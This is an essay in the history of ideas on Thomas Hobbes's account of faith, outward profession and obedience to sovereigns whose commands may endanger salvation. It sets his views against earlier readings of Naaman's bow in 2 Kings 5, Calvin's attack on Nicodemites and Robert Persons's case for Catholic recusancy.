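# Hobbes on inward faith, outward obedience and commands that endanger salvation

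## The conflict between God's commands and a ruler's, and Naaman before Hobbes

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) is best known for arguing that people can live in peace only under a ruler whose authority they do not dispute. He held that the sovereign, the person or assembly with supreme power in a commonwealth, decides what the clergy may teach and how everyone worships in public. He also held that no command can make anyone believe something or stop believing it. He concluded from these two claims that a Christian whose sovereign orders him to deny Christ may usually do so in words, provided he keeps his faith inwardly. This conclusion shocked many of his readers. Hobbes's main scriptural precedent was a short exchange in the Second Book of Kings, in which a Syrian general named Naaman tells the prophet Elisha that he will have to bow in a pagan temple.

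The conflict between God's commands and a ruler's was an old problem, and a familiar one in seventeenth-century England. Suppose the king orders every parish to worship from a book that one parishioner thinks idolatrous. He may lose his soul if he goes, but if he stays away he risks a fine, prison or, in some reigns, death. The New Testament has a text to support each choice. When the council in Jerusalem forbids the apostles to preach, Peter replies, "We ought to obey God rather than men" (Acts 5:29). But in Romans 13 Paul tells Christians to submit to the higher powers because God ordained them, and in the King James version he warns that those who resist "shall receive to themselves damnation", so the parishioner might also endanger his soul by staying away.

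Peter's answer is also harder for the parishioner to apply than it seems, because Peter had his orders from Christ in person, while the parishioner has a Bible that learned men read in contrary ways and a choice of preachers. Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that a man who knows which of two contrary commands is God's should obviously obey it, but that people commanded in God's name often cannot tell whether the command comes from God or from someone using his name for private ends. He calls this difficulty the most frequent pretext of sedition and civil war in Christian commonwealths.

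If each subject decides for himself what God commands, the law binds only those who agree with it. But a sovereign who decides for them may command something that would damn them. Hobbes wanted the sovereign to decide without putting his subjects' salvation at risk. From 1640 onwards, he argued that a subject must obey every command he can obey without forfeiting eternal life. His solution therefore depends on how few commands fall outside that rule.

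### Hobbes and the covenant of obedience

Hobbes was the son of a clergyman and spent most of his working life as tutor and secretary to the Cavendish family, earls of Devonshire. The quarrel that shaped his politics was partly about worship. In 1637 Charles I imposed a new prayer book on Scotland. Scots who thought it popish rose against it, and the war that followed left the king so short of money that he had to summon Parliament in 1640. That May Hobbes finished *The Elements of Law*, which circulated in manuscript. In November, afraid that Parliament would punish him for defending royal power, he left for Paris, where he stayed eleven years. He published *De Cive* there in Latin in 1642, the year fighting broke out in England, and enlarged it in 1647. *Leviathan*, in English, appeared in London in 1651, two years after the king's enemies tried and beheaded him. Hobbes blamed much of the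 conflict on preachers of several churches, who he thought had taught people that they might disobey the king for the good of their souls.

All three books rest on one argument. Without a common power, everyone decides for himself what his safety requires, and because people also fear and compete with one another, they end up at war. To escape, they make a covenant in which each gives up the right to govern himself and promises to obey one person or assembly, on condition that the others do the same. Thinking a law mistaken does not then entitle a subject to withdraw his obedience, because the covenant was meant to stop such private disagreements from determining whether people obey.

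In *Leviathan* Hobbes added the idea of authorization, by which each subject counts the sovereign's acts as his own. A subject cannot accuse his sovereign of wronging him, because he would be accusing himself.

Subjects do not give up every right in the covenant. Hobbes held that a promise not to defend oneself against force is void, because people enter the covenant to stay alive and cannot be understood to have given up the right to protect their lives. A condemned man may therefore resist the executioner, even when the sovereign has condemned him justly. A subject may refuse an order to kill, wound or starve himself, need not confess to a crime without assurance of pardon, and in some cases may decline to fight as a soldier. He may use these liberties to save his own life, but Hobbes did not let him take up arms against the commonwealth to defend someone else.

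But the reasoning behind them is hard to limit. If no one can covenant away his defence against the hangman, it is not clear how he could covenant away his defence against eternal death, which is worse. A subject sincerely afraid of damnation would seem to have the best excuse of all for disobeying. A philosopher can try to avoid that result by showing that obeying the sovereign almost never damns anyone. Naaman is a nearly ideal example, because he is a believer who bows before an idol and goes home in peace.

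### The general and the prophet

Naaman commands the army of the king of Syria and has a skin disease that English Bibles call leprosy. An Israelite girl, captured in a raid and now serving his wife, says that the prophet in Samaria could heal him. When Naaman arrives with his horses and chariots, the prophet, Elisha, stays inside and sends a messenger to tell him to wash seven times in the Jordan. Naaman is insulted, but his servants persuade him to wash, and he recovers.

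Later readers argued over five verses, 2 Kings 5:15–19. Naaman returns with his whole company and declares that there is no God in all the world except in Israel. He offers Elisha a present, which Elisha refuses. Then he asks for as much Israelite earth as two mules can carry, because from now on he will sacrifice to no god but the Lord. The English Annotations on 2 Kings 5 (1645), compiled by clergymen, explain that he wanted the earth for an altar and thought the soil of Israel holier than that of Syria.

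Naaman then makes an exception to these promises. When his master the king worships in the house of Rimmon, a Syrian storm god, the king leans on Naaman's hand and Naaman bows too. He asks that the Lord pardon him for bowing. Elisha replies, "Go in peace", and Naaman leaves. Elisha's servant Gehazi runs after Naaman and lies to get some of the silver Elisha had refused, and Elisha punishes Gehazi with Naaman's leprosy.

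The story is difficult to explain whether Elisha disapproved or gave permission. If he disapproved, why does a prophet who punishes greed so severely say only goodbye when Naaman tells him about the idolatry? Anyone who thinks he gave permission has to explain why Naaman asks for pardon, since no one needs pardon for what he is allowed to do.

### Permission, pardon or goodbye

Part of the dispute is about how to translate one Hebrew verb. Roger Omanson and John Ellington (2008), in *Translation commentary on 2 Kings 5:18*, point out that the same verb describes what the king does in the temple and what Naaman does there. In the Geneva Bible, the version most widely read in Elizabethan homes, the king goes in to "worship" while Naaman only "bows". In the Douay-Rheims Bible, whose Catholic translators published this part in 1609, both men "adore". English Protestants therefore read a milder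 account of Naaman's act than English Catholics did. The Hebrew verb does not settle whether Naaman worshipped, because the Old Testament also uses it for bowing to kings and brothers.

Naaman also mentions his bow in the house of Rimmon twice in the same request. Omanson and Ellington report that some scholars attribute the repetition to a copyist's error, while others think he was flustered because he knew the request was offensive. If the second group is right, Naaman did not regard his bow as innocent court etiquette.

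Protestant annotators of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries mostly read Elisha's reply as a farewell, not as approval. According to the notes in the Geneva Bible, Naaman's conscience troubles him, and the prophet does not approve the act but bids him farewell in the ordinary way. The English annotators of 1645 agree that "Go in peace" is a usual parting phrase and implies no approval of a sinful intention. Giovanni Diodati, who translated the Bible into Italian at Geneva, says that the prophet does not approve this "division of the heart and the act of the body", a fair description of what Hobbes would soon defend. The Protestant commentators Franciscus Junius and Johannes Piscator went further. According to George Leo Haydock (1849), they read Elisha as telling Naaman to forget his old religion and promising to pray that God will keep him out of danger.

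They were right that "Go in peace" is a farewell, but this does not help them much. The English annotators cite the parallel of Exodus 4:18, where Moses asks his father-in-law Jethro for leave to return to Egypt, and Jethro's "Go in peace" both says goodbye and grants the request. Omanson and Ellington add the priest Eli's parting words to Hannah, which go on to wish that God may grant what she has asked. When someone has just made a request, a friendly goodbye without any objection is naturally taken as consent, or at least as reassurance. Omanson and Ellington conclude that Elisha seems to imply that the Lord would forgive what Naaman was going to do.

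Other interpreters avoided the difficulty by placing the bowing in the past. The Hebrew for "when my master goeth" is an infinitive, something like "in my master's going", and has no tense. The annotators of 1645 noted that the same forms describe past events elsewhere, as in the headings of Psalms 51, 52 and 54. The Hebraist John Lightfoot translated the verse accordingly, so that Naaman confesses to having bowed with the king in the past. John Gill adopted this reading in the eighteenth century in his commentary on 2 Kings 5:18, and called Naaman's words the language of a true penitent. Adam Clarke, in his *Commentary on 2 Kings 5:18*, insisted on it, explaining that the usual translation would amount to a doctrine of indulgences and would let people do unlawful acts for political purposes.

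That is a reason for wishing the verse meant something else. The grammar allows Naaman to be asking pardon for past acts, but the context counts against that reading. He has just said what he will do from now on, and an exception to a promise covers the same period as the promise. It would also be strange for a man who had worshipped Rimmon all his life on his own account to ask forgiveness only for the times when he was supporting the king.

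Catholic commentators such as Richard Challoner, the English bishop who revised the Douay Bible in the eighteenth century, held that Elisha did allow the bow and that it was not an act of worship. Challoner argued that Naaman had to bow when the king did because the king leaned on him, and that onlookers understood this because Naaman openly professed the true God. The story gives this some support, since Naaman renounced other gods in front of his retinue and asked for two mule-loads of Israelite soil to take home. But it ends before he reaches Damascus, so Challoner was guessing about what anyone in the temple understood. Naaman also asked for pardon, which he would not have done if he had found this explanation sufficient.

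Other views were harsher or gentler. Logos' *How Do We Interpret Naaman and His 2 Mule Loads of Earth?* quotes one older opinion that Elisha left Naaman alone, as God leaves hypocrites who are "joined to idols". It contrasts this with the suggestion of Matthew Poole, a seventeenth-century commentator, that Elisha accepted the new convert's profession and put off the harder lesson to a better time. The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops publishes a Bible whose note on the verse says that Elisha approves.

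The lenient readings are, on balance, stronger, because Naaman is talking about the future and Elisha sends him away reassured. But they do not establish a general permission. If Elisha meant that God would forgive the bow, then bowing remains a sin, and Naaman has a prophet's word that it will not be held against him in his circumstances. A Christian who has no such word from a prophet cannot rely on Naaman's. For the story to help him, the bow must have been blameless for a reason that also applies to other people. Hobbes, who wrote flatly that the prophet "approved", needed this stronger reading.

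### Nicodemites and Calvin's reply

By then people had been citing Naaman in religious disputes for a century. In France in the 1530s and 1540s, many people who had accepted the Reformation still went to Mass, because they could be burned for heresy. Their critics called them Nicodemites, after Nicodemus, the Pharisee in John's Gospel who visits Jesus by night. The French reformer John Calvin popularized the name and attacked the practice for years. The Free Presbyterian Church of Scotland lists his main tracts on the subject from 1536 to 1544, beginning with *On Shunning the Unlawful Rites of the Ungodly*, a long letter to his friend Nicolas Duchemin.

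The case for conforming had some force. Conformers could argue that God looks at the heart, so a person who inwardly despises a ceremony gives it nothing, and that Paul himself says an idol is nothing in the world. Open refusal would orphan children and leave France without reformers, while those who kept quiet could teach their households and wait. The people asking for martyrs were safe in Geneva. And if a prophet could send Naaman back to the house of Rimmon in peace, a notary in Lyon should not have to burn for sitting through a Mass.

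Calvin replied that God claims the body as well as the soul. He argued that people worship with their knees and mouths, and that outward acts must matter because the faithful remnant in Elijah's time are identified as those who have not bowed the knee to Baal. The foreword to the Reformation Heritage Books edition of two of his early letters notes that some people thought themselves faithful as long as they did not actually venerate the images, and that Calvin told them this was not enough. Nicodemus came to Jesus by night when he was still ignorant, but after the crucifixion he openly helped to bury him, and Calvin held that those who wanted Nicodemus's name should follow his later example too. He advised believers to emigrate or, if they could not, to stay away from Mass. Anyone too weak to do either should at least admit that he was sinning and beg God for mercy.

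That last recommendation looks much like what Naaman did. According to Logos, Calvin compared Naaman with Cornelius, the Roman centurion whom Peter baptizes in Acts, and credited him with genuine faith, so he could not dismiss him as a hypocrite. Diodati later offered a reading that suited this position, in which Naaman meant only to honour the king, not to worship the idol, but by his own admission still sinned. This reading takes Naaman's plea for pardon seriously and denies the Nicodemites their precedent, because a man who asks forgiveness for an act concedes that it is wrong. It still does not explain why Elisha raised no objection if Naaman was about to sin knowingly and repeatedly.

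When Mary I restored the Mass in England in 1553, Protestants there had to decide, as French Protestants had, whether to attend. Books encouraged them to refuse, among them Peter Martyr's *A Treatise of the Cohabitation Of the Faithful with the Unfaithful*, which its printer issued together with a sermon by the Zurich minister Heinrich Bullinger on confessing and denying Christ. Within a year of Mary's death in 1558, English Catholics had to decide whether to attend Protestant services.

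### English Catholics in Protestant churches

Parliament's Act of Uniformity of 1559 required everyone without a reasonable excuse to attend the parish church, and fined absentees twelve pence. Catholics who refused became known as recusants. Many others attended, but often found a pretext to avoid communion. Their neighbours called them church papists, and stricter Catholics called them schismatics. In 1580 the Jesuits Edmund Campion and Robert Persons arrived from the Continent to end the compromise, and the next year Parliament raised the fine to twenty pounds a month, which could ruin a gentleman.

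Persons (1580), in *A Brief Discours containing certain Reasons*, explained to the queen why Catholics should stay away. The book names Douai as its place of printing, but the Folger Shakespeare Library's catalogue traces it to a secret press at East Ham, just outside London. Persons begins from a premise that Hobbes would share. Conscience, he says, depends on judgment and understanding, and not on the will, so Catholics cannot reshape theirs to please a superior. Hobbes would argue that since a ruler cannot reach belief, outward compliance leaves it unharmed. Persons concludes that compliance is deadly. A man who cannot change his judgment and acts against it does what he believes to be evil, and Paul teaches in Romans 14 that this is sin even when the act is good in itself. A pagan who swore out of fear that there was a Messiah would be swearing to the truth and damning himself. Persons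 would not, he says, compel a Jew to swear to the Trinity for ten thousand worlds. (He did allow magistrates to coerce heretics, whom he regarded as deserters from a church they had once joined. His tolerance had limits that happened to suit his side.)

Persons also gives reasons that concern other people. One is scandal, which in theology means leading others into sin by example. A gentleman who goes to the Protestant service draws his wife, children and servants after him, and if they lose their faith he must answer for their souls, even if his own is safe. Persons cites the aged Eleazar in the Second Book of Maccabees, whose captors offered to let him eat lawful meat and pretend it was the forbidden sacrifice. Eleazar chose death so that the young would not think he had gone over to the pagans.

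Another reason is what the act means. In Italy, Persons observes, a Jew has to wear a yellow cap, so a Christian who puts one on in effect declares himself a Jew. Churchgoing had become a similar sign in England, and any gesture could become one. To "lift up a straw to the devil" as a sign of obedience would be as bad as denying the creed word by word.

The conformists' best argument was that a mark means what people agree it means. If the whole parish knows that Catholics attend because of the fine, their attendance is evidence of little besides the fine, and a Catholic could make this clearer still by announcing that he came only out of obedience to the queen. Persons anticipated this argument. He says such a protest makes things worse, because the man is telling the world that he is acting against his conscience, as Pilate did when he declared Christ innocent, washed his hands and condemned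 him anyway. Besides, the emperors who persecuted the early Christians had also asked only for outward conformity. If obedience were a good excuse in England, it would have been a good excuse in Rome, and the martyrs would have died needlessly.

The appeal to the martyrs is powerful for anyone who already honours them. The reply about protesting is weaker because it assumes that going to church is wrong regardless of what it signifies, which the conformist denies.

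Persons did think that a Catholic might enter a Protestant church during service, on four conditions. His business there must be purely temporal. It must be a particular task, not just a general order to come "for obedience". Other people must know what the task is. And he must show the service no reverence, such as kneeling or taking off his hat, beyond what he would show if no service were going on. A nobleman who carries the sword before the queen to her chapel meets all four conditions, and according to Persons, Naaman did too, since his job was to hold up the king. The word "adore" in the Latin Bible is no objection, because the same word describes Jacob bowing to Esau and Abigail bowing to David.

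Naaman fits the first condition well and the fourth badly, since he bowed in the temple and would have had no reason to bow there if the king had not been worshipping. Persons seems to have seen the difficulty and to have had no conclusive reply, because he gives several more answers in case this one fails. One is that Naaman, in the Latin text, asks Elisha to pray for his pardon, so "Go in peace" may have promised only a prayer. Another is that Elisha may have indulged a beginner, as Paul circumcised Timothy for the sake of the weak and later condemned the practice. Persons also argues that Naaman's country was wholly pagan, so his bow could not mislead fellow believers there.

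One of these answers does hold up. Persons remarks that Naaman "went not upon commandment to show his religion as our men do". The king of Syria wanted an arm to lean on and, as far as the chapter shows, had no interest in what his general believed. Queen Elizabeth's Catholics, by contrast, were ordered to attend church as a sign of conformity in religion. A sovereign who tells his subject to say that he does not believe in Christ is giving the same kind of order.

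## Hobbes's first answer, 1640 to 1642

In the two books he wrote before *Leviathan*, Hobbes held that a Christian must refuse a command that endangers salvation and, if necessary, die for refusing. But he spent most of his effort showing that a Christian would hardly ever receive such a command. He thought people in England and Scotland could have safely obeyed nearly every command they had refused for the sake of their souls.

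### Scruples of conscience in *The Elements of Law*

Hobbes devotes a chapter of *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* to the problem (part 2, chapter 6, or chapter 25 in editions that number the chapters continuously). He presents it as an objection to his whole system. Christians already have the word of God as a rule for their actions, and they must follow God's commands where these differ from a man's. It therefore seems that no Christian may lawfully covenant to give a man general obedience.

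Hobbes considers the difficulty recent and local. The ancient Jews did not have it, because the law of Moses was both their civil law and God's law. The Greeks and Romans worshipped as their civil laws directed. Catholics in the pope's own territories escape it because their ruler also interprets Scripture for them. It troubles only Christians who interpret the Bible for themselves or follow interpreters the sovereign has not appointed. This may be historically true, but it explains only why some people never noticed a conflict. A subject of the pope who privately thought the pope had misread Scripture would have had the same problem as the English parishioner.

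Hobbes tells the people who do feel the scruple that human laws bind their actions but not their consciences. A law about what people think would have no effect, because only God could tell who was keeping it. Weber (2010), in *The Development of Thomas Hobbes' Religious-Politico Thought*, points out that the barrier is a lack of knowledge. Hobbes was a materialist who held that thoughts and gestures are both matter in motion, but other people can see only the gestures. The freedom is also narrower than it sounds, because Hobbes counts the tongue among the parts of the body through which conscience "breaks out" into action. The law can therefore make a parishioner say Amen, whatever he thinks of the prayer book.

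Persons had argued that a man who says Amen against his own judgment sins, whatever the Amen means. Hobbes agrees that whatever a man does against his conscience is sin. But he argues that conscience is only a man's settled judgment, and that someone who has transferred his right of judging to another has made the other's judgment his own. He therefore acts according to his conscience when he obeys the law, "but not his private conscience". Acting against his private conscience is a sin only where the law has left him free to choose.

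This argument is better than it looks. Suppose two farmers let an arbitrator fix the boundary between their fields. The loser can think the arbitrator was wrong and still move his fence with a clear conscience, because he also thinks he should keep the agreement. Hobbes can say the same of a subject who kneels when the law requires it. But the farmer risked only a strip of land. A subject who believes he will lose eternal life by kneeling has no reason to think he was entitled to risk that, and giving the sovereign the right to decide does not change what he believes about kneeling.

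Hobbes also distrusts the people who ask for liberty of conscience. He observes that they go on to ask for liberty of action, then for liberty to persuade others, and finally for the sovereign to permit no opinions but theirs. Later events partly supported him. Nauta (2002), in *Hobbes on Religion and the Church*, recalls that English Presbyterians tried later in the decade to set up a harsh and intolerant church government of their own. But Hobbes's argument does not address someone who only wants to stay home from church on Sunday.

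Hobbes has less trouble with Peter's reply to the council that forbade him to preach. He sees no reason for Christians to quote it against rulers who command the preaching of Christ. Under a Christian sovereign, God forbids obedience only when the commanded action implies a denial of the faith necessary to salvation. Hobbes asks why anyone would risk death by displeasing his superior, except from fear of a worse death hereafter. He calls the necessary beliefs "fundamental" and every other doctrine a "superstruction". A sovereign who allows Christianity compels nobody to renounce the fundamentals, so his subjects can obey him without risking damnation.

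### Covenants and the fear of damnation

At the end of the chapter Hobbes turns to the remaining case, that of Christians whose sovereign is an infidel. He asks whether a man who comes to believe in Christ after submitting to an infidel's authority must still obey him in matters of religion. His answer is unusually tentative. It "seemeth reasonable to think", he says, that if the man is content to lay down his life without resistance rather than obey, he has sufficiently discharged himself.

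Hobbes gives two reasons without clearly separating them. One is that people enter covenants of obedience to preserve their lives. A man who gives up his life has given back everything the covenant was meant to secure for him, so the sovereign has nothing further to claim. In *De Cive*, Hobbes clarifies the idea by comparing two promises. A man can promise that the other party may kill him if he fails to perform, but he cannot promise not to resist when the other party comes to kill him. The Christian who refuses the infidel's command and dies for it has kept a promise of the first kind.

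The other reason is that no covenant binds anyone further than to endeavour. Results are not wholly in our power, so we promise only our best effort. Hobbes then argues from the fear of death to the greater fear of damnation. If a man cannot be sure of doing even a just duty when it means certain death, others have even less reason to expect him to do something "for which he believeth in his heart he shall be damned eternally".

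The argument depends on a view of human psychology. In *De Cive* Hobbes explains that a man can fear death so much that he cannot help trying to avoid it, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. He adds that the authorities take criminals to punishment in fetters or under strong guard, which they would hardly do if they thought the criminals' own covenants would keep them from resisting. Fear of hell can be just as strong as fear of death.

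Hobbes concedes a great deal by making the test what the man believes, whether or not he is right. An unfounded fear of hell can paralyse someone as thoroughly as a well-founded one. The reasoning also applies whether or not the sovereign is an infidel. Charles I was a baptized Christian, but that did not make a Scot in 1637 any more able to use the new prayer book if he was convinced it would damn him. Hobbes would reply that the rest of the chapter had proved the Scot's fear groundless. But if the proof does not convince the Scot, the argument from endeavour seems to excuse him too.

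Hobbes does not concede a right of resistance. The man he excuses must be willing to die, and the passage neither removes the sovereign's right to kill him nor gives anyone else a right to rescue him. The excuse covers only religion, so the man must still pay taxes to an infidel sovereign.

Hobbes does not permit the believer to comply, either. Weber reads the *Elements* as requiring Christians to submit even when that means renouncing Christ aloud, because God will look at the heart. Hobbes adopted a similar view in *Leviathan*, but it is hard to find in the 1640 text. There he says that the acts a Christian must not perform are those that imply a denial of saving faith, and the believer he describes under an infidel ruler chooses death. Weber relies on Hobbes's remark that God takes the will for the deed, but in this chapter Hobbes uses it to explain how people whose conduct falls short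 can still count as righteous.

### Faith and profession in *De Cive*

In the summer of 1641 Hobbes wrote to the Earl of Devonshire that the dispute for precedence between the spiritual and the civil power had lately caused more civil wars in Christendom than anything else. Nauta quotes the letter as evidence that Hobbes already wanted all church government to depend on the state. In the final chapter of *De Cive*, published in 1642, Hobbes discusses more fully what such a state may ask of a believer. The chapter's best-known phrases in English come from the translation printed in London in 1651 as *Philosophicall Rudiments Concerning Government and Society*.

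Hobbes begins the chapter in *De Cive* with the rule that it is unjust to disobey a command if a subject can obey it without hazard to his eternal salvation. If the command is to do something that God punishes with eternal death, it would be madness not to choose a natural death instead, and he quotes Matthew 10:28, "Feare not them who kill the body, but cannot kill the Soule." Calvin and Persons could both have accepted this; the dispute was over which commands endangered salvation. Hobbes compares subjects who cannot tell which commands do so with sailors steering between Scylla and Charybdis, who often run upon both.

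Hobbes then says that salvation requires faith and obedience. He defines obedience as a sincere will to obey, because nobody since Adam has obeyed perfectly. A Christian must want to obey the moral law, the sovereign's commands in temporal matters and the church's laws in spiritual ones. Hobbes thus includes Paul's warning in Romans 13 to those who resist in the meaning of "obedience".

Hobbes defines faith by separating it from other ways of granting that something is true. People often grant propositions they do not believe. They suppose a thing to see what follows from it, agree with someone out of politeness, or "professe, or confesse by outward tokens" because they fear the law.

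When people do believe a proposition, they believe it either because of the proposition itself or because of the person who tells them. A man who remembers what the words "two", "three" and "five" stand for knows that two and three make five. If he is unsure what the words in a proposition mean but still relies on his own reasoning, he has an opinion. Faith is assent that rests on trust in someone else, whom we think too learned to be mistaken and have no reason to suspect of deceiving us. Hobbes says that faith swallows a proposition whole, while knowledge takes it "broken, and chewed". He compares a believer who tries to demonstrate the mysteries of religion by natural reason to a sick man who insists on chewing his bitter pills and vomits them up.

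On this account, people can profess a faith without believing it. Faith is an inward persuasion and profession is "an outward obedience", so reciting a creed is an act of obedience, like paying a tax. If a sovereign orders the recital, all his subjects can comply, whatever they believe. If fear of the law is an ordinary reason for professing, a profession made under threat is poor evidence of what the speaker believes. The church papists had needed that point against Persons. Hobbes does not yet use it to excuse a denial of Christ.

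### The one necessary article

Hobbes thinks the only belief a Christian needs for salvation is that Jesus is the Christ, meaning the king whom God promised through Moses and the prophets and who would come to found God's kingdom. He argues first from the purpose of the Gospels. He goes through Matthew almost chapter by chapter, from the genealogy that traces Jesus to King David to the placard on the cross, and finds that everything in it serves to establish this claim. John says outright that he wrote so that his readers might believe that Jesus is the Christ and so have life (John 20:31). The apostles' enemies understood their preaching the same way, and in Acts 17 they accuse them of teaching that there is "another king, one Jesus".

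All this makes the article central to Christianity, but it does not show that believing the article is sufficient for salvation. For that, Hobbes relies on other texts. Christ called his yoke easy, yet nothing would be harder than Christianity if salvation required a correct inward opinion on every doctrine that the churches dispute. The thief crucified beside Jesus said only "Lord remember me when thou comest into thy Kingdome", and he had no time for further instruction. In Acts 8 Philip baptizes an Ethiopian eunuch who declares that Jesus Christ is the Son of God, and Hobbes infers that a belief sufficient for baptism is sufficient for salvation. In 1 Corinthians 3 Paul says that Jesus Christ is the only foundation, on which some people build with gold and others with wood, hay and stubble. Paul adds that fire will destroy the bad work but that its builder will be saved.

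If Hobbes is right that the building materials stand for doctrines, the passage from Corinthians is the best of these, because in it Paul expects God to save people who hold and teach errors. The thief is weaker evidence, since God might ask less of a dying man than of a bishop. Hobbes had already answered this objection in the *Elements*, where he says that a better instructed Christian may owe more obedience but not more faith. His answer is consistent, but it mostly repeats what the bishop's critics would deny.

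Hobbes twice uses Romans 10:9 in the *Elements*, though the verse is awkward for him. In it, Paul promises salvation to anyone who confesses the Lord Jesus with his mouth and believes in his heart that God raised him from the dead. This suggests that the necessary creed is short, but Paul requires confession as well as belief. Since Hobbes treats profession as separate from faith, he should explain why the verse includes both. He left it out of the proofs in *De Cive*.

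Hobbes expected clergymen to dislike the doctrine, which he admits in an explanatory note is "somewhat new", and he tries to reassure them that the one article contains many others. He says that to call Jesus the Christ is to call him the Son of God, born of a virgin, who died for the sins of those who believe in him. Jesus must also have risen from the dead, or he could not reign, and other people must rise too, or he could not judge them. On his account, the article contains the whole Apostles' Creed. Hobbes also grants that professing many further articles may be necessary to salvation if the church commands it, because profession is part of obedience. But he denies that people are damned for lacking inward assent to all those articles, so long as they do not contradict them and submit when told to.

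A one-line creed is useful to a subject because he can tell at a glance whether a command violates it, but the more Hobbes includes in it, the more commands might violate it. In the *Elements* he had included the divinity of Christ, saying this was against the "new sect of Arians", who denied it. If a king who calls himself a Christian imposes an Arian creed, then by Hobbes's account he is ordering his subjects to deny the faith that saves them, and they will have to recognize this for themselves. Hobbes also counts as fundamental whatever people can "evidently" infer from the article, without saying to whom the inference must be evident.

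Hobbes is severe about renouncing the article. Those who know God only by natural reason commit treason against him by atheism or by denying that he governs the world. The old covenant with Israel added idolatry to these crimes, and the new covenant adds apostasy, which Hobbes defines as renouncing the article after receiving it. Contradicting a lesser doctrine that a lawful church has settled is only disobedience. Hobbes makes no exception for someone who renounces Christ only in words, although earlier in the same chapter he had drawn the distinction he needed to make one.

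### "Goe to Christ by Martyrdome"

Hobbes applies this to rulers by arguing that sovereigns who profess to be Christians cannot command their subjects to deny Christ, because giving the command would amount to professing that they are not Christians. A king who gave it would count as an infidel sovereign, for whom Hobbes has separate advice. It is therefore true almost by definition that no Christian king orders a denial of Christ. But this does not help subjects whose ruler commands the Mass and sincerely believes it to be the purest Christianity, as Mary I of England did.

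*De Cive* contains one safeguard against a Christian ruler's mistakes. In the preceding chapter, as Nauta explains, Hobbes says that the sovereign must interpret Scripture through properly ordained clergy, who receive infallibility in matters of faith by the laying on of hands. Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, takes this as a real duty to uphold the orthodoxy of the apostolic church. Nauta disagrees, citing another historian, Johann Sommerville, who points out that Hobbes names no law that could impose such a duty. Nauta holds that the sovereign imposes it on himself. That seems the better reading, and it leaves the subject no better protected, because nobody may force the king to listen to his clergy.

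Under an infidel sovereign, the subject owes the usual obedience in temporal matters, but in worship "some christian Church is to be followed". Hobbes's reason is that God speaks about supernatural things only through Christian interpreters of Scripture. This is a large exception for a writer so anxious to keep religion in the sovereign's hands, and he says very little about it. It is unclear which church he means. He has just repeated that a church and a Christian commonwealth are the same thing, and a pagan king does not rule a Christian commonwealth. Believers who meet without the king's permission are not, by the preceding chapter's definition, a church that can decide anything. Following a foreign church would mean taking religious orders from another country's ruler, which Hobbes thought no sovereign should allow. The believer seems to be left to choose a church by private judgment.

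If a Christian's church forbids what his sovereign commands, he cannot obey both. Hobbes says we must not resist princes even when we cannot obey them, because resistance would violate our civil covenant. "What must we doe then?" he asks, and answers, "Goe to Christ by Martyrdome." Hobbes adds that anyone who thinks this a hard saying certainly does not believe with his whole heart that Jesus is the Christ, or he would long to die and be with him. Hobbes says such a person is pretending to be a Christian to escape the obedience he promised.

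This is harsh, but it makes some political sense. A sovereign cannot directly tell the man who fears hell from the man who dislikes being governed. If refusing always means death, the second man will probably obey. But many sincere believers are also afraid to die. Peter denied Christ three times in one night, and few Christians have concluded that his faith was insincere. In *De Cive*, a frightened believer may neither obey nor resist, and if he hesitates, Hobbes calls him a hypocrite. Hobbes later allowed him, in *Leviathan*, to bow as Naaman did.

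That change is easy to miss in accounts that stress how steady Hobbes's views on religion were. Nauta finds no fundamental reversal between the early books and *Leviathan*, and Springborg, in *Hobbes on religion* (2006), says that he modified details while the grand structure of his arguments stayed the same. They may well be right about the sovereign's power over the church, but Hobbes did change his answer on whether a Christian has to die rather than obey an infidel's order to deny Christ.

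The ban on resistance also seems to conflict with the liberty Hobbes leaves a condemned man to defend himself. If a thief may struggle with the hangman, why may a Christian not do the same? Perhaps the thief is excused by uncontrollable fear, which a man who longs to be with Christ does not feel. More probably, the resistance Hobbes forbids is something larger than a prisoner's struggle, such as the armed defence of other people, which the covenant rules out. On that reading, a congregation may not fight to save its minister, though he may still defend himself.

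### Whether a shorter creed removes the conflict

Hobbes's argument about belief is not circular, although he promises to show that subjects can safely obey the sovereign and then seems to let the sovereign decide what is safe. He argues for the one necessary article from Scripture and claims that the texts prove it "let who will be the Interpreter". He also places it above every human authority. The article is older than the church, and because Paul told the Galatians to reject even an angel who preached a different gospel, Hobbes concludes that Christians should not trust the church against it either. No sovereign could make the article false or add a second necessary article.

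But a sovereign could order people to say that a second article was necessary for salvation. Suppose the king's bishops declare that nobody can be saved without inwardly believing every doctrine of the Church of England. Hobbes says that subjects must not contradict what a lawful church has determined. A subject who agreed with Hobbes would then have to profess that the one article is not enough, while believing that it is. Hobbes would probably not have minded, since he would have seen this as just another outward profession.

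The charge of circularity has more force when it comes to acts of worship. The people who refused to conform were seldom afraid that they believed too little. Persons's recusants thought that going to the Protestant service was itself a sin, and the parishioner thinks his prayer book is idolatrous. Shortening the list of necessary beliefs helps neither of them, because they need to know which acts will damn them. Hobbes himself classes idolatry with apostasy as treason against God. In a note to an earlier chapter of *De Cive*, he says that where God has expressly forbidden idolatry by covenant, a subject must not worship an image even if the commonwealth commands it. So a Christian has to refuse at least one commanded act besides denying Christ.

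Hobbes holds that the sovereign decides whether kneeling before the bread and wine is idolatry. In his view, questions of worship belong to the church, the church is the Christian commonwealth, and obeying its laws is part of what salvation requires. If the subject decided instead, his private judgment would again determine whether he obeys. But when the sovereign decides, the sovereign's authority is what makes the kneeling safe, and the proofs from Matthew and John contribute nothing. The argument therefore reassures only a subject who already accepts these claims about the church and obedience, and the subject who fears that kneeling is idolatry does not.

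Within months, a French reader named Deshommeaux complained that Hobbes joins the supreme priesthood to the office of prince, which would give the world as many heads of religion as it has princes (letter of September 1642, quoted by Nauta). Hobbes himself says that church laws differ from one commonwealth to another. A family that moved from Kent to Normandy would therefore have to change what it professed, but could go on believing what it liked. Hobbes would take this as a sign of how little is at stake between the two churches, but a family that thinks one of them worships idols would disagree.

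At the end of the chapter, Hobbes explains why so many people think that more is at stake. He argues that most religious controversies are really about sovereignty, profit or glory. Whoever has final authority to interpret Scripture, or can forgive sins and excommunicate, will command absolute obedience from anyone who believes that his salvation depends on the judgment, so disputes about those powers are disputes about sovereignty. Disputes about purgatory and indulgences are about profit. Free will and the manner of Christ's presence in the sacrament are questions for philosophers, and men quarrel over them for the glory of winning. Hobbes therefore finds it unsurprising that each party declares its own tenets necessary to salvation.

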